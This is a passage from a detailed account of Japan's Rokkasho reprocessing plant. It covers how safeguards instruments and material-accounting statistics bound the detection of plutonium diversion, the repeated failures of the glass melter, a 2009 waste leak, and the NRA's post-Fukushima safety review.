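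Powder needed different instruments. The 142 neutron detectors beside the process boxes each pick up neutrons from neighbouring boxes as well as their own, so the software has to work out how the plutonium is distributed. A simplified case with two boxes shows the principle. Suppose each detector registers 100 counts a second for every kilogram in its own box and 20 for every kilogram next door. If the readings are 220 and 140, the amounts A and B must satisfy

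220 = 100A + 20B

140 = 20A + 100B

so box A contains 2 kg and box B contains 1 kg. Reading the first detector alone would have given 2.2 kg for box A. The numbers 100 and 20 have to come from calibration. During the active test, staff put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes, compared them with the readings and adjusted the calibration.

JNFL's engineers did this work while testing the ovens that turn solution into powder. They reported in *Results of Active Test of Uranium-Plutonium Co-denitration Facility at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that the instruments performed as expected and were effective for accounting and safeguards. This is the most direct evidence that the powder detectors worked with real plutonium. It comes from the company whose accounts the instruments help to check, although the IAEA and Japan's inspectors used the same system of 142 detectors.

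The finished powder went into cans, three to a canister. A scale accurate to better than 0.042% weighed each canister empty and then full. Weight alone can't distinguish plutonium from uranium, so other instruments in the same enclosure measured the canister's contents. One set of detectors counted neutrons that arrive together, a sign that atoms are splitting spontaneously, as those of some plutonium isotopes do. Two rings of these detectors, with different sensitivity to slow neutrons, let the software correct for moisture. Three gamma detectors, one for each can, checked JNFL's figures for the mixture of plutonium isotopes, and a camera read the canister's number.

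If a canister's reading had differed from JNFL's declaration at this point, inspectors could still have measured it again. A second measurement would have been much harder once the canister was in the store, so neutron counters and eight cameras tracked the canisters along the two routes there.

### Hulls, crates and drums

Some plutonium also leaves with the empty hulls and the end pieces of the fuel assemblies, which JNFL put into drums after dissolving the fuel. Three neutron counters on each of the two hull lines measured the drums, and cameras combined with radiation detectors followed them to storage. JNFL's own monitor used a different technique, so its results were partly independent of the counters' results.

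The inspectors' counters relied on the ratio of plutonium to curium in a sample of the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledged that experts still disagreed about whether undissolved fuel clinging to the hulls has the same ratio as the solution. If the ratio differs by 10%, the plutonium estimate is wrong by 10%. For ordinary hulls this is a small error in a small quantity, but it would matter more if someone had deliberately left fuel undissolved.

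At an earlier plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, and so was not measuring the plutonium in the solid particles. The particles went on through the process and ended up in the high-level waste. Inspectors thought the unmeasured plutonium had contributed both to the difference from the reactor's figures and to the MUF. Rokkasho has a centrifuge to remove such solids, but inspectors still have to account for what it collects.

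For crates of low-level waste that contained fission products, the inspectors again counted neutrons from curium, using ratios that JNFL supplied. Waste from the powder section contained separated plutonium and no useful curium, so they measured a random selection of those crates with a detector that detects neutrons from plutonium. They also checked drums from that section with a gamma detector, which took about fifteen minutes per drum. They expected the gamma detector to be sensitive enough to detect less than 1 g of plutonium, so someone removing 8 kg in amounts too small to detect would need more than 8,000 drums.

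### How well the monitors worked

Rokkasho had more than fifty measuring and monitoring systems, most of them working without an inspector present. By the time the IAEA wrote its programme for 2008–2009, it had installed, tested and authorised most of the systems for use in inspections. The exception was the detector for glass canisters, because JNFL had not yet made any glass. The programme also listed improving the systems' reliability as a goal, so some of them presumably failed more often than the agency wanted.

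Neither the programme nor the two American reviews gave failure rates, counts of false alarms or inspector-days, which limits any claim about performance. An accurate detector can still be a burden if it stops every few weeks or raises an alarm whenever JNFL rinses a pipe.

The alarm rate matters because there is so much data. A vessel that sends a reading every three minutes produces 480 a day. If all 92 vessels did so, inspectors would receive about 16 million readings a year. A rule that misfired on only one reading in 100,000 would still produce about 160 false alarms a year, and inspectors would also have neutron counts and camera pictures to review. Looking for whole transfers instead of judging each reading separately reduces the number of false alarms, but the software has to recognise every normal way of running the plant. The European Commission's support programme was due to keep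 helping the IAEA test and improve this software until 2009.

The central computer system was also incomplete. During the tests, inspectors used an early version for only some of its intended tasks and had separate programs for particular instruments. The IAEA planned to install a fuller version in early 2008, before commercial operation, and to add the remaining packages later that year. Inspectors could probably still compare a tank reading with a declaration and a laboratory result, but with more work by hand than the designers had intended.

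At Tokai, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts and brought in more for the monthly inventory. Rokkasho is much larger and a long way from Vienna, so the agency relied more heavily on instruments there. Inspectors did not have to stand beside the process as much, but someone still had to review the recordings, and reviewing camera pictures remained slow even with improved software. Ehinger and Johnson thought the designers had sometimes installed a camera where a more inventive automatic system would have worked.

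Johnson and Ehinger warned that unattended equipment could defeat its purpose if it needed a lot of maintenance. They wanted state-of-health data detailed enough for technicians in Vienna to diagnose a fault and talk an inspector through the repair. They also recommended components that an inspector could unplug and replace from a stock kept at the plant.

Despite all this equipment, Ehinger and Johnson judged that the observations of well-trained inspectors in the plant were the most valuable resource. The IAEA planned to revise its training manual using experience from the active test, and it arranged for Rokkasho inspectors to visit La Hague, a similar plant in commercial operation, in October 2007.

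### How much plutonium, and how uncertain

Rokkasho held 737 kg of plutonium at the end of 2006 and 2,612 kg a year later, according to CNIC's *Japanese Inventory of Separated Plutonium at 31 December 2007*. Of the 2,612 kg, 1,747 kg was in containers as oxide and 865 kg was still in solution or at another stage before storage. CNIC's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that JNFL had 3,283 kg of MOX powder in store by November 2007. In *Data*, Ban attributed most of the 2007 rise in Japan's domestic plutonium stock to the tests.

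A final total of about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium is consistent with these figures. The first two steps yielded 737 kg from about 90 tonnes of fuel, or 0.82%. At that rate, 430 tonnes of fuel would yield 3.5 tonnes of plutonium, and the fuel in later steps probably contained a little more because it had a higher burn-up. JNFL had also planned to make 7 tonnes of MOX powder. The powder from 2006 was about 46% plutonium by weight, so 7 tonnes would contain 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. The total would also include any plutonium that remained in solution.

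Applying the IAEA's 1% standard to 3.6 tonnes gives a standard deviation of 36 kg, or four and a half significant quantities. With the error rates used earlier, the alarm threshold would be 59 kg. Inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 119 kg or more, nearly fifteen significant quantities.

That calculation treats the tests as a single balance, but the safeguards rules required a physical inventory at least every fourteen months. Calendar years roughly approximate those periods. JNFL separated about 740 kg in 2006, 1,875 kg in 2007 and 990 kg in 2008, so the standard deviations would be about 7, 19 and 10 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in 2007 would be 62 kg. The combined standard deviation for all three years would be about 22 kg if the errors were independent and partly cancelled, but the full 36 kg if the same badly calibrated tank had caused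 them every year.

Shorter balance periods meant less throughput to measure, but this did not solve the problem because inspectors still had to measure the large stock inside the plant. In 2007, JNFL separated an average of 51 kg every ten days. A 1% error in measuring that is about half a kilogram, and if it were the only error, inspectors could detect a loss of less than 2 kg. But each balance also needs two measurements of the plant's contents, which were 865 kg at the end of 2007. An error of 0.5% in measuring them would be 4.3 kg. If the errors at the start and end of the period were independent, the detectable loss would rise to about 20 kg. The true figure was probably lower, since solution left undisturbed in the same tank carries much the same error both times and most of it cancels.

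### The dispute over large plants

The critics' main objection was that safeguards could not detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in time. Lyman argued that neither the yearly accounts nor the more frequent ones could do so at a plant this size. Shortly before the tests, Nuke Info Tokyo went further and called the IAEA's decisions "essentially political rather than scientific". On this view, Japan was going to open the plant whatever the statistics showed, and the agency changed its idea of adequate safeguards to fit that decision.

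JNFL did not dispute the statistics. Fujimaki conceded that even with the most accurate modern instruments, the diversion of a significant quantity would be hidden by measurement error. For this reason, the company had proposed several layers of safeguards, which it compared to the multiple barriers that protect a nuclear reactor. Johnson and Ehinger called process monitoring the "center piece" of the approach. Naito cited the international forum of 1988 to 1992, which had found that advanced techniques made effective safeguards feasible at a large plant.

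The two sides therefore agree about what the accounts can do, but disagree about how much the other layers add. The case for those layers is strongest against a sudden theft. A tank gauge can show when during a period a loss happened, which, as the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) pointed out, MUF cannot. At 200 g a litre, 8 kg of plutonium is 40 litres of solution. In a 1,000-litre tank measured to 0.05%, the uncertainty is half a litre, so the removal of 40 litres at once would be unmistakable, though the yearly balance would almost certainly miss it.

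Monitoring is weaker against slow theft and substitution. Taking a fifth of a litre a day would remove the same 40 litres in 200 days, and each day's loss would be smaller than the gauge's uncertainty. A thief could also replace the missing solution with a liquid of similar density, leaving the pressure readings unchanged. Samples would reveal the swap, but inspectors take them only at intervals. JAEA and JNFL later designed a neutron detector to monitor plutonium in solution just after purification, and *Feasibility Study Result of Advanced Solution Measurement and Monitoring Technology* describes work on extending the idea to more radioactive liquids. This research suggests that measuring volume and density was not enough.

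The comparison with reactor safety is also flawed, because the state that runs a reprocessing plant could falsify several records at once, whereas failures of a reactor's pumps and valves are not coordinated. If three layers of safeguards each have an even chance of missing a theft, all three will miss it one time in eight when they fail independently, but half the time when they all depend on the same false signal. At Rokkasho, eighty of the monitored vessels used JNFL's sensors, and JNFL also supplied the ratios for some waste and the isotope figures for the powder.

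The IAEA had independent instruments on the twelve most important vessels, took its own samples and checked the isotope figures with its own gamma detectors. This is a good reason to think the extra layers helped a great deal, but nobody has shown that they raised the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss within a month to any particular level. The critics are right that the system has not been shown to meet the detection goal, but they go too far if they assume the whole system is as limited as the accounts.

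In June 2008 the IAEA formally concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in Japan in 2007, according to Japan's science ministry, MEXT. The conclusion covered the whole country and drew on more than the instruments at one plant. The IAEA judged that the evidence showed no diversion, but its conclusion gave no estimate of how large a diversion at Rokkasho could have escaped notice.

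### What partial operation could test

The active tests answered practical questions that earlier tests with water, acid and depleted uranium had left open. Inspectors could calibrate the powder detectors with plutonium and find out whether vials of real solution reached the laboratory on time. JNFL could use the full-size equipment to test its formulas for calculating the contents of the columns and evaporator. Software engineers got records of real transfers, including the irregular ones that happen when operators are learning to run a plant.

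The tests could not show how the system would cope with sustained full production. JNFL sometimes cut 4.8 tonnes of fuel a day, which would contain roughly 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, but it did not sustain that rate. In 2007 it separated less than a quarter of the plutonium the plant should produce in a full year. At full output there would be more samples to analyse, more transfers to explain and less time to resolve one discrepancy before the next arrived. Inspectors also got a poor record of normal operation, because long stops and repeated restarts made so much of what they recorded unusual.

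Processing more fuel would not by itself have settled the dispute, because if nobody steals anything, inspectors can learn how often their system raises false alarms but not how often it would miss a theft. To measure missed thefts, someone would have to stage removals without warning the people reviewing the data, or insert false losses into real records, and count how many the reviewers caught. Ehinger and Johnson did not describe any such trial at Rokkasho. Without one, the estimate of how well the combined system would detect a diversion remains expert judgement.

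JNFL poured its first radioactive glass on 5 November 2007, twenty months into the tests, when the final part of the process had barely started. Inspectors needed a steady supply of real canisters to learn how well the IAEA's canister detector worked. But JNFL soon had trouble with the glass melter, and the plutonium in the liquid waste stayed under safeguards.

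## Failures of the glass melter, 2007–2013

Most of Rokkasho's process came from France, but its glass melters are Japanese. In a 2013 statement, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan said that JAEA had developed the technique at Tokai and JNFL had scaled it up. The French first dry the waste to a powder, then melt it with glass in a metal vessel heated by an induction coil. By 2013 they had filled more than 18,000 canisters this way, but the vessels wear out quickly and are difficult to make large. Rokkasho's melters take the waste as a liquid, so drying, chemical conversion and melting happen in one tank.

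### How the melter works

Rokkasho has two melters, A and B, each lined with heat-resistant brick. They stand in a steel-lined cell that is too radioactive for people to enter, so operators rely on cameras, a crane and a remote-controlled arm. Kanehira (2017), a JNFL engineer, described how the melters make glass.

Liquid waste and glass beads enter the melter continuously from above. The water boils off and the remaining salts turn into oxides, forming a crust on top of the molten glass. The crust gradually melts into the glass beneath it. Molten glass conducts electricity, so a current between two main electrodes heats it from within, to about 1,200°C. Electric heaters above the surface add more heat.

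Before pouring, operators also pass a current down to an electrode at the bottom to warm the glass in the narrow base. They then heat the outlet nozzle with a high-frequency coil until glass runs through it into a steel canister, which holds about 400 kg. Each melter is designed to make 43 kg of glass an hour and fill a canister roughly every ten hours, according to figures JNFL gave Aomori Prefecture in 2011. The regulator required JNFL to show that each melter could process 70 litres of liquid waste an hour.

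When JNFL enlarged the Tokai design, it reduced the share of glass released in each pour. Tokai's melter holds at most about 880 kg of glass and releases 300 kg at a time, about a third of its contents. Rokkasho's holds up to 4,500 kg but releases only 400 kg, or 9%. In *ガラス固化技術開発施設（TVF）における洗浄運転の実施可否等について* (2022), a paper on whether Tokai's melter needed flushing, JAEA inferred that metals that do not dissolve in the glass would remain in the larger melter after each pour.

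### Metals that settle and salts that separate

Spent fuel contains the platinum-group metals ruthenium, rhodium and palladium. According to Japan's industry ministry, these metals are troublesome because they dissolve poorly in glass, thicken it and conduct electricity well.

In the melter, they sink and collect on the sloping floor. Current then flows through the deposit in preference to the surrounding glass. The heat that a current produces is

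heat per second = current² × resistance

so if a deposit halves the resistance between two electrodes, the same current produces half the heat. The glass at the bottom cools and thickens, and it drains more slowly. A slow pour probably also carries out less of the metal, which would make the next pour worse.

Molybdenum and sulphur can cause a different problem by separating from the glass as a runny mixture of salts, called yellow phase because of its colour. In *Issues Associated with Yellow Phase Formation and Other Disruptions*, Sakai, Weisenburger and colleagues (2024) concluded from the operating data that these salts could collect at the bottom and clog the nozzle before the metals had built up there. Both problems make the glass pour poorly, so operators could not identify the cause from that symptom alone.

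Critics thought JNFL should have expected this. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant Problems with the Production of Glass Canisters* argued that any chemist would doubt whether glass could absorb metals with such high melting points. Tokai had already had trouble with these metals. It had replaced its melter with a modified one between 2002 and 2004 and filled only 244 canisters in twelve years, according to CNIC.

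### Three failed attempts

JNFL first poured glass from the melter on 5 November 2007. Less than two months later, the glass was thicker and took twice as long to drain, and on 27 December JNFL began cleaning out the melter. CNIC counted 21 canisters at that point, but a later issue of its newsletter put the number at about 40 to 60 before JNFL stopped to look for a remedy.

The failure affected the rest of the active test. CNIC reported that JNFL needed more liquid waste to complete step 4, so in January 2008 it cut up 30 tonnes of fuel reserved for step 5. JNFL was therefore producing more waste while it still could not reliably turn the existing waste into glass.

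In June 2008 JNFL gave the government a plan for steadier operation. The company would mix the waste with a non-radioactive imitation, feed it faster and adjust the power to keep the crust stable. While the melter was idling, operators would keep the bottom cooler, because metals sink more slowly in cooler, thicker glass. When pouring slowed to a set level, they would flush the melter by feeding it imitation waste without platinum-group metals and draining the glass.

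JNFL restarted at noon on 2 July. CNIC reported that the glass stopped that evening almost as soon as it began to flow, and that an alarm shut the test down two hours later. JNFL later told the Atomic Energy Commission that the nozzle had been too cool, so thick glass had come out at an angle, touched a deposit on the heating coil and piled up until it blocked the outlet. The company increased the coil's power and had operators watch each pour by camera, ready to stop the melter if the stream bent again.

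The third attempt, on 10 October, went better at first. The melter poured steadily for about fifteen batches and then needed flushing, which worked. On 23 October JNFL began adding a second kind of waste, which contained solids that the nitric acid had not dissolved, mainly platinum-group alloys and powder from the fuel's metal casing. This added more of the metals that had caused the first failure. After only five batches, the melter needed flushing again.

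This time flushing did not help enough, so operators pushed a metal rod into the melter to stir the glass at the bottom. The rod got stuck, and on 10 December they lowered a camera and found that it had bent. A closer inspection on 22 December also revealed a damaged ceiling brick. Asaishi (2026), who leads a group of plaintiffs suing to stop the plant, says the piece that fell from it weighed about 6 kg. JNFL attributed the damage to a crack that formed earlier, when the company let the heaters cool too quickly.

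### The leak of January 2009

During the repairs, JNFL removed the device that feeds waste into the melter. On 16 December workers closed the open pipe with a metal plate and reused an old gasket, because they expected no liquid to reach it.

Compressed air lifts waste from the feed tank to the melter. Even when the lift is not in use, a little air flows through it to stop contamination from spreading. JNFL later found that this air had been flowing at about 65 litres an hour instead of the normal 20, which was enough to push liquid up to the plate. The company suspected that a blockage had cleared by itself or that a worker had knocked a valve, but could not determine which.

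Liquid began leaking from the tank at about four in the afternoon on 9 January 2009, at first at about 12 millilitres a minute, or 17 litres a day. The tank's level reading always fluctuated, so staff did not notice the drop until 12 January, when 40 or 50 litres had leaked. They took another nine days to find the leak.

Several things misled the staff. Much of the liquid evaporated from the steel tray under the pipe before it could reach the pot, where a gauge would have detected it. When the level in the pot did rise on 15 January, during work on the ventilation system, they thought water had come in from a seal. Over the next few days, the gauge repeatedly triggered alarms, and they worked to clear its blocked measuring pipe. On 21 January, after analysing a sample from the pot, they finally turned a camera on the plate and saw liquid dripping from it.

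JNFL tightened the bolts by remote control. It estimated that about 150 litres had leaked and recovered about 16 litres from the pot. It reported no effect on people or the environment. The same joint leaked again on 1 February.

The leak resembled a slow theft, in that each day's loss was within the normal variation of a gauge and staff had an innocent explanation for each later warning. Afterwards JNFL required staff to watch long-term trends in its tanks of high-level waste and concentrated plutonium solution, as well as the periodic readings they already took. The readings came from the company's own operating instruments. In its account, JNFL did not mention whether the inspectors' monitoring system had registered the loss.

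### The full-size mock-up at Tokai

JNFL did not put real waste through a melter again until 2012. It needed to find out why the glass had poured badly, but it could not freely take samples or test changes inside a radioactive melter. So from November 2009 it ran experiments at Tokai on a full-size mock-up called KMOC, using non-radioactive simulated waste.

Sakai and colleagues found that the operating procedures from JNFL's earlier full-scale mock-up tests, which used imitation waste, were inadequate for the real melters. JNFL could compare the new experiments with records from Rokkasho, which it had lacked during the earlier tests. It made this comparison from July to October 2010, and in November the government accepted its proposed operating conditions.

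JNFL concluded that it had not understood the waste well enough, had set inadequate operating limits and had not trained operators to respond when the melter's condition changed. It also admitted in a 2013 presentation that it had lacked adequate procedures and spare parts for foreseeable faults.

In response, JNFL fitted more thermometers, because operators could not control the glass temperature without knowing it accurately. It set limits for the temperature and the build-up of metals, installed equipment to supply imitation waste, and replaced the unit that connects melter A to the canister. Operators from Rokkasho went to Tokai to practise on the mock-up.

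Sakai and colleagues supported diluting the waste and flushing the melter regularly as short-term measures. However, they pointed out that both add material that contains no waste from spent fuel, so the plant has to fill, store and eventually bury more canisters.

JNFL planned to heat the melters in mid-March 2011 and begin preliminary tests in early April, but the earthquake of 11 March prevented this. The preliminary tests began in June 2012, so the earthquake and its aftermath accounted for about fourteen months of the three-and-a-half-year halt. In 2011, JNFL checked the glass-making equipment before the earthquake, again in April and May, and in October after finishing the changes.

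### The trials of 2012 and 2013

JNFL tested melter B first, with imitation waste and then real waste. Melter B produced ten batches in July 2012, and JNFL tested melter A with imitation waste in August.

The main trial of melter B ended on 3 January 2013. According to World Nuclear News' *Trial operation of Rokkasho furnace*, the melter produced 30 batches. JNFL used the first five to check how the glass temperature responded to electrical power, and the next twenty to show that it could keep the temperature within limits. A final test, from 31 December to 3 January, confirmed that the melter met the required rate of 70 litres an hour.

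That leaves five batches for the capacity test. The Japanese government later estimated that 223 cubic metres of liquid waste would fill about 430 canisters, which is roughly 520 litres per canister. If the test canisters were typical, the five took about 2,600 litres of liquid waste, which a melter would process in 37 hours at the required rate. The test therefore showed that melter B could run at its design capacity for a day or two, but not that it could do so for months.

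Melter A was due to follow in March or April. Asaishi listed another stoppage in February 2013, when foreign material blocked a nozzle. Melter A's trial ran from 8 to 26 May and produced 25 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho steps forward* reported it as the end of the plant's active tests.

### Had JNFL solved the problem?

In October 2013 JNFL told the Atomic Energy Commission that it had overcome the technical problems through the mock-up tests and the changes to its equipment, and that it had kept the melters stable with the most difficult waste it expected in normal operation. Only the state's inspection of processing capacity remained, which JNFL said had no direct bearing on safety.

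The regulator had not accepted those trials as the required inspection. In July 2013 JNFL asked for the inspection to go ahead, but the NRA was about to introduce new safety rules and put off the decision until they were in force. According to 美浜の会ニュース (2025), the newsletter of an anti-nuclear group in Osaka, the NRA still regarded the inspection as suspended since 27 December 2007.

Kuboki, a member of the same group, made a more technical objection using JNFL's own charts (Kuboki 2026). JNFL's measures of metal build-up include how long the bottom of the melter takes to heat and the electrical resistance there when the current reaches 200 amperes. Kuboki argued that both measures worsened in the May 2013 trial and did not return to their starting values after flushing. If so, flushing slowed the build-up without fully reversing it, and a longer run might have ended like the earlier ones.

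Kuboki also thought the trials had filled too few canisters. JNFL counted the trials as 80 canisters' worth of operation, but only 55 canisters contained real waste. At full output, the two melters would each have to fill about 500 canisters a year. Melter B's thirty batches equalled about three weeks' production at that rate.

JNFL's list of remaining tasks partly supports the critics. The company wanted to try waste from fuel with different burn-ups, test more combinations of waste and increase throughput gradually. These are reasonable steps for a new operator, but they mean JNFL had not yet demonstrated the full range of normal operation. By 2017 Kanehira was reporting that regular flushing with imitation waste kept the existing design stable.

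Later experience at Tokai shows that a few weeks of stable pouring do not prove that a melter's problems are solved. JAEA reported to the NRA that it had planned to fill 60 canisters there in 2022 but stopped at 25, including those used to empty the melter, because platinum-group metals had reached the permitted limit. The comparison with Rokkasho is imperfect because Tokai's melter is much smaller and its metals stick to the upper part of the sloping floor, where JAEA did not expect flushing to remove them. But JAEA had been working on the same basic design since the 1990s and still misjudged how long a run would last.

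JNFL has also developed a replacement. The present melter's floor is an upside-down pyramid with sides at 45 degrees, while the new melter's floor is a cone with sides at 60 degrees and extra heating at the bottom. A full-size mock-up poured 40 batches of imitation waste without flushing. JAEA found in its own experiments that a new bottom shape helped discharge ruthenium oxide. In April 2026 JNFL was preparing to install the new melter at Rokkasho in the 2029 financial year.

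The melters have a design life of only about five years, so JNFL would have needed new ones anyway, and the replacement does not prove that it considered the old ones a failure. The trials suggest that JNFL had learned to operate the existing melters for a few weeks at a time with regular flushing. It had not shown that they could keep up with the plant for a year. In September 2026, campaigners were still questioning the NRA about whether JNFL should make more glass before completion.

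### Plutonium left in the liquid waste

Because the melters failed, some plutonium that should have left the accounts as measured glass stayed in tanks of liquid waste.

Inspectors have to infer a canister's plutonium from its curium, whose neutrons hide the plutonium's own signal, as *Application of NDA technique for Pu/U solid waste at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explained. At Tokai, Nakatani, Yoshioka and colleagues, in *The Development of Vitrified Waste Coincidence Counter*, described a detector for the specific purpose of ending safeguards on glass. Chemists first analyse the liquid waste to find its ratio of plutonium to curium. Then

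plutonium in canister = curium in canister × (plutonium ÷ curium in the liquid)

If the detector finds 30 g of curium and the liquid contains 2 g of plutonium for each gram of curium, the canister contains 60 g of plutonium.

Leaving the waste as liquid does not in itself create MUF. In the accounts, the plutonium stays in the closing inventory instead of moving to shipments of measured waste, and JNFL subtracts it in either case. But if the waste stays liquid, someone has to measure its plutonium again at the next inventory.

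The amount of plutonium in the waste depends on how well the solvent extracted it. JNFL separated about 3.6 tonnes in the active tests, so every 0.1% lost to the waste would be about 3.6 kg. If the loss was 0.2%, the waste would contain about 7.2 kg, close to one significant quantity, and a 10% measurement error would be about 0.7 kg. That is small compared with the standard deviation of at least 22 kg for the tests as a whole, so the unvitrified waste is unlikely to have added much uncertainty to the overall balance.

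The failures left inspectors with liquid waste in tanks, which was harder to measure than glass in canisters. The contents of a canister are fixed, but water can evaporate from a tank and solids can settle in it, so a sample may not represent the whole. In an extreme case of evaporation, the liquid in the collecting pot after the January 2009 leak had about four times the expected concentration of caesium. Plutonium could also remain in the melters. A full melter holds as much glass as about eleven canisters, and inspectors could not weigh that glass or count it as finished waste.

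JNFL's reports on the melter do not describe the IAEA's response. Judging by the agency's rules, the liquid probably stayed under safeguards, because its plutonium was still recoverable. JNFL would have declared the liquid's volume and plutonium content, and inspectors would have checked both. The IAEA may also have changed how often it sampled the tanks or what it required at the annual inventory.

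The detector for glass canisters had little to measure. JNFL made 346 canisters during the active tests, about four months' worth at full production, in short runs years apart. Some came from flushing, so they would have contained less curium than normal waste and given a weaker signal. Adding imitation waste should not change the ratio of plutonium to curium, because it contains neither. The undissolved solids that JNFL added in October 2008 could have changed it, because plutonium and curium may stick to the particles in a different ratio from the one in the liquid.

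In 2026 the tanks still held 229 cubic metres of high-level liquid waste. Kuboki calculated from the government's estimate that this would fill about 442 canisters, nearly 100 more than JNFL had made. One melter running continuously at 70 litres an hour could process it in about 136 days.

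## The safety review after Fukushima and the postponements, 2011–2024

JNFL finished its last glass-making trial on 26 May 2013, but the NRA was then writing stricter safety rules in response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. JNFL had built Rokkasho under a permit from 1992, and it could not start commercial reprocessing until it had shown that the plant also met the new rules.

The rules for reprocessing plants took effect on 18 December 2013. JNFL first needed the NRA's permission for a revised basic design, then its approval of the detailed designs, and finally its confirmation of the company's own inspections. The Japan Times reported that month that JNFL hoped to have permission by October 2014. Shunichi Tanaka, then the NRA's chairman, said he could not tell how long the assessment would take. The NRA took six and a half years to assess the basic design.

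### What the new rules added

Under the old rules, JNFL had to show that the plant could withstand a defined set of faults and natural events. The new rules required it to plan for more severe versions of those events and for others, such as tornadoes and volcanic ash. JNFL also had to assume that some of its safety systems had failed and show how it would limit the damage from what the NRA calls a severe accident.

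The main severe accident at a power reactor is a core meltdown. Rokkasho has no core, but it has tanks of hot, radioactive liquid. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Business Permit of JNFL Rokkasho Reprocessing Facility* (2020) lists six kinds of accident that JNFL had to consider. Uranium or plutonium could collect in a vessel and start a nuclear chain reaction. Liquid waste could boil dry if its cooling failed. Radiation splits water and releases hydrogen, which could build up in a tank and explode. The organic solvent could catch fire or explode. The other two are serious damage to fuel in the storage pool and any other leak of radioactive material.

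The time the waste would take to boil depends on how long the fuel has cooled. Concentrated liquid waste from fuel that has cooled for four years gives off about 10,000 watts per cubic metre. If the liquid stores heat about as well as water and loses none to its surroundings, it would warm from 30°C to boiling point in about eight hours. Waste from fuel that has cooled for fifteen years gives off 3,600 watts per cubic metre and would take about 23 hours. During the review, JNFL raised the minimum cooling time before shearing from four years to fifteen, but kept a safety design that could handle the hotter fuel. The longer wait also affects safeguards, because eleven more years of decay removes about a third of the curium whose neutrons the waste detectors count.

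If cooling failed, JNFL planned to pump water directly into the vessels and cooling coils and send the vapour through alternative filters. For a chain reaction, it planned equipment that would automatically add a neutron absorber and divert the radioactive gas into a storage tank. The NRA checked that any release would stay below 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 or its equivalent. The calculated release was 0.002 terabecquerels if boiling, a hydrogen explosion and damage in the pool all happened together. If the measures to stop the waste from drying out failed, the figure rose to 5 terabecquerels, a twentieth of the limit.

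The new requirements for tornadoes and earthquakes conflicted at one of the plant's cooling towers. JNFL had to fit its two outdoor cooling towers with steel nets to protect them from tornado winds of 100 metres a second. One tower stood on the roof of the building where the shears cut the fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reprocessing plant delayed by another year*, the weight of a net there would have affected the building's resistance to earthquakes. JNFL therefore decided to build a new tower on the ground.

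To prepare for volcanic eruptions, JNFL had to design buildings to carry 55 cm of ash and emergency generators to run for seven days. The NRA also told the company to check two volcanoes every year, because geologists had found traces of ancient flows of hot ash and gas on the site.

The NRA let JNFL calculate the risk of an aircraft crash separately for each stage of the process. The highest result was 4.6 in 100 million a year, below the threshold of 10 in 100 million, so the company did not have to add protection. The six results add up to about 24 in 100 million, although that sum counts shared equipment, such as emergency power, more than once.

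### Approving the basic design, 2014–2020

JNFL applied on 7 January 2014. Much of the early work concerned earthquakes. JNFL had estimated that the nearby Deto Seiho fault was about 10 km long, but raised the figure to 11 km after the NRA asked for more surveys. JNFL also added to the set of ground motions that the plant must withstand, eventually bringing the total to ten.

The review stopped in 2017 because of JNFL's own poor maintenance. In August that year, about 800 litres of rainwater ran from a pipe pit into a building with an emergency diesel generator. The leak was embarrassing because Fukushima had lost its emergency generators to flooding. CNIC's *Rokkasho Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility* reports that investigators found nobody had opened the pit's inspection port in the 14 years since the facilities were built. JNFL's logbook said "no abnormalities found" because staff had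 mistaken a neighbouring cable pit for the pipe pit. Photographs from site inspections showed traces of leakage, but staff had reported no problem.

The false entries matter more for safeguards than the water does, because inspectors also use JNFL's records. A log that staff have carefully filled in for the wrong pit looks the same as a correct one.

On 11 October 2017 the NRA concluded that JNFL had violated its safety rules (The Japan Times, 2017). Kenji Kudo, then JNFL's president, said he would put inspections of the whole plant ahead of the safety application. To regain control of its maintenance, the company had to identify all of its machinery, about 600,000 items by CNIC's account. The review resumed in May 2018 (The Japan Times, 2018).

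The suspension lasted about seven months, less than a tenth of the time between application and permit. The NRA's own pace must also have contributed to the delay. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body, noted that the NRA identified its main points of interest only in February 2019, five years after JNFL applied. When the NRA issued its draft approval in May 2020, its new chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, attributed the long wait to the suspension over quality control, a reorganisation of the review and detailed discussions near the end.

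The NRA then invited public comments, which Nuclear Engineering International described as largely critical. It also asked the industry minister whether the plant fitted national energy policy, because it had never made a decision affecting the operation of a reprocessing plant. The minister replied that it did, according to JAIF's *NRA Permits JNFL to Alter Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. The NRA approved the basic design on 29 July 2020.

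### Explaining 25,000 pieces of equipment

In the design and construction review, JNFL had to show that its detailed designs conformed to the basic design. It divided the work into two applications and submitted the first on 24 December 2020. The NRA approved this on 21 December 2022, and JNFL submitted the second five days later. JNFL expected the NRA to review the second application in about a year, and inspections to take another four to seven months.

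JNFL accepted much of the blame for the slow first application. According to World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant completion delayed again*, the company cited poor communication with the NRA and between its own departments. It had also failed to realise that it needed to change parts of the design that regulators had approved years before.

The second application ran into the same problem on a larger scale. It covered about 25,000 pieces of equipment, so JNFL sensibly shortened the work by sorting similar items into groups and explaining a representative of each. But in a presentation to Aomori Prefecture in February 2025, JNFL admitted that it had only described its existing designs, without showing how it had got from each rule to a design that met it. It had also lacked an overall plan for its explanations to the NRA.

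The other large problem was the ground model. Engineers specify the design earthquake in firm rock below the site, then calculate how the shaking changes as it travels up to each building. Soft layers can amplify the shaking, so the result depends on the ground beneath each one. JNFL had used a model that predated the new rules. It divided the site into three zones and used average ground properties for each.

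Averaging ground conditions across a zone can hide important differences between buildings. If the ground amplifies shaking by a factor of 1.2 under one building and 1.6 under another, an average of 1.4 would overstate the shaking at the first and understate it at the second by an eighth. JNFL drilled more boreholes, divided the site into ten zones and calculated new ground motions. It then had to reassess its earthquake design.

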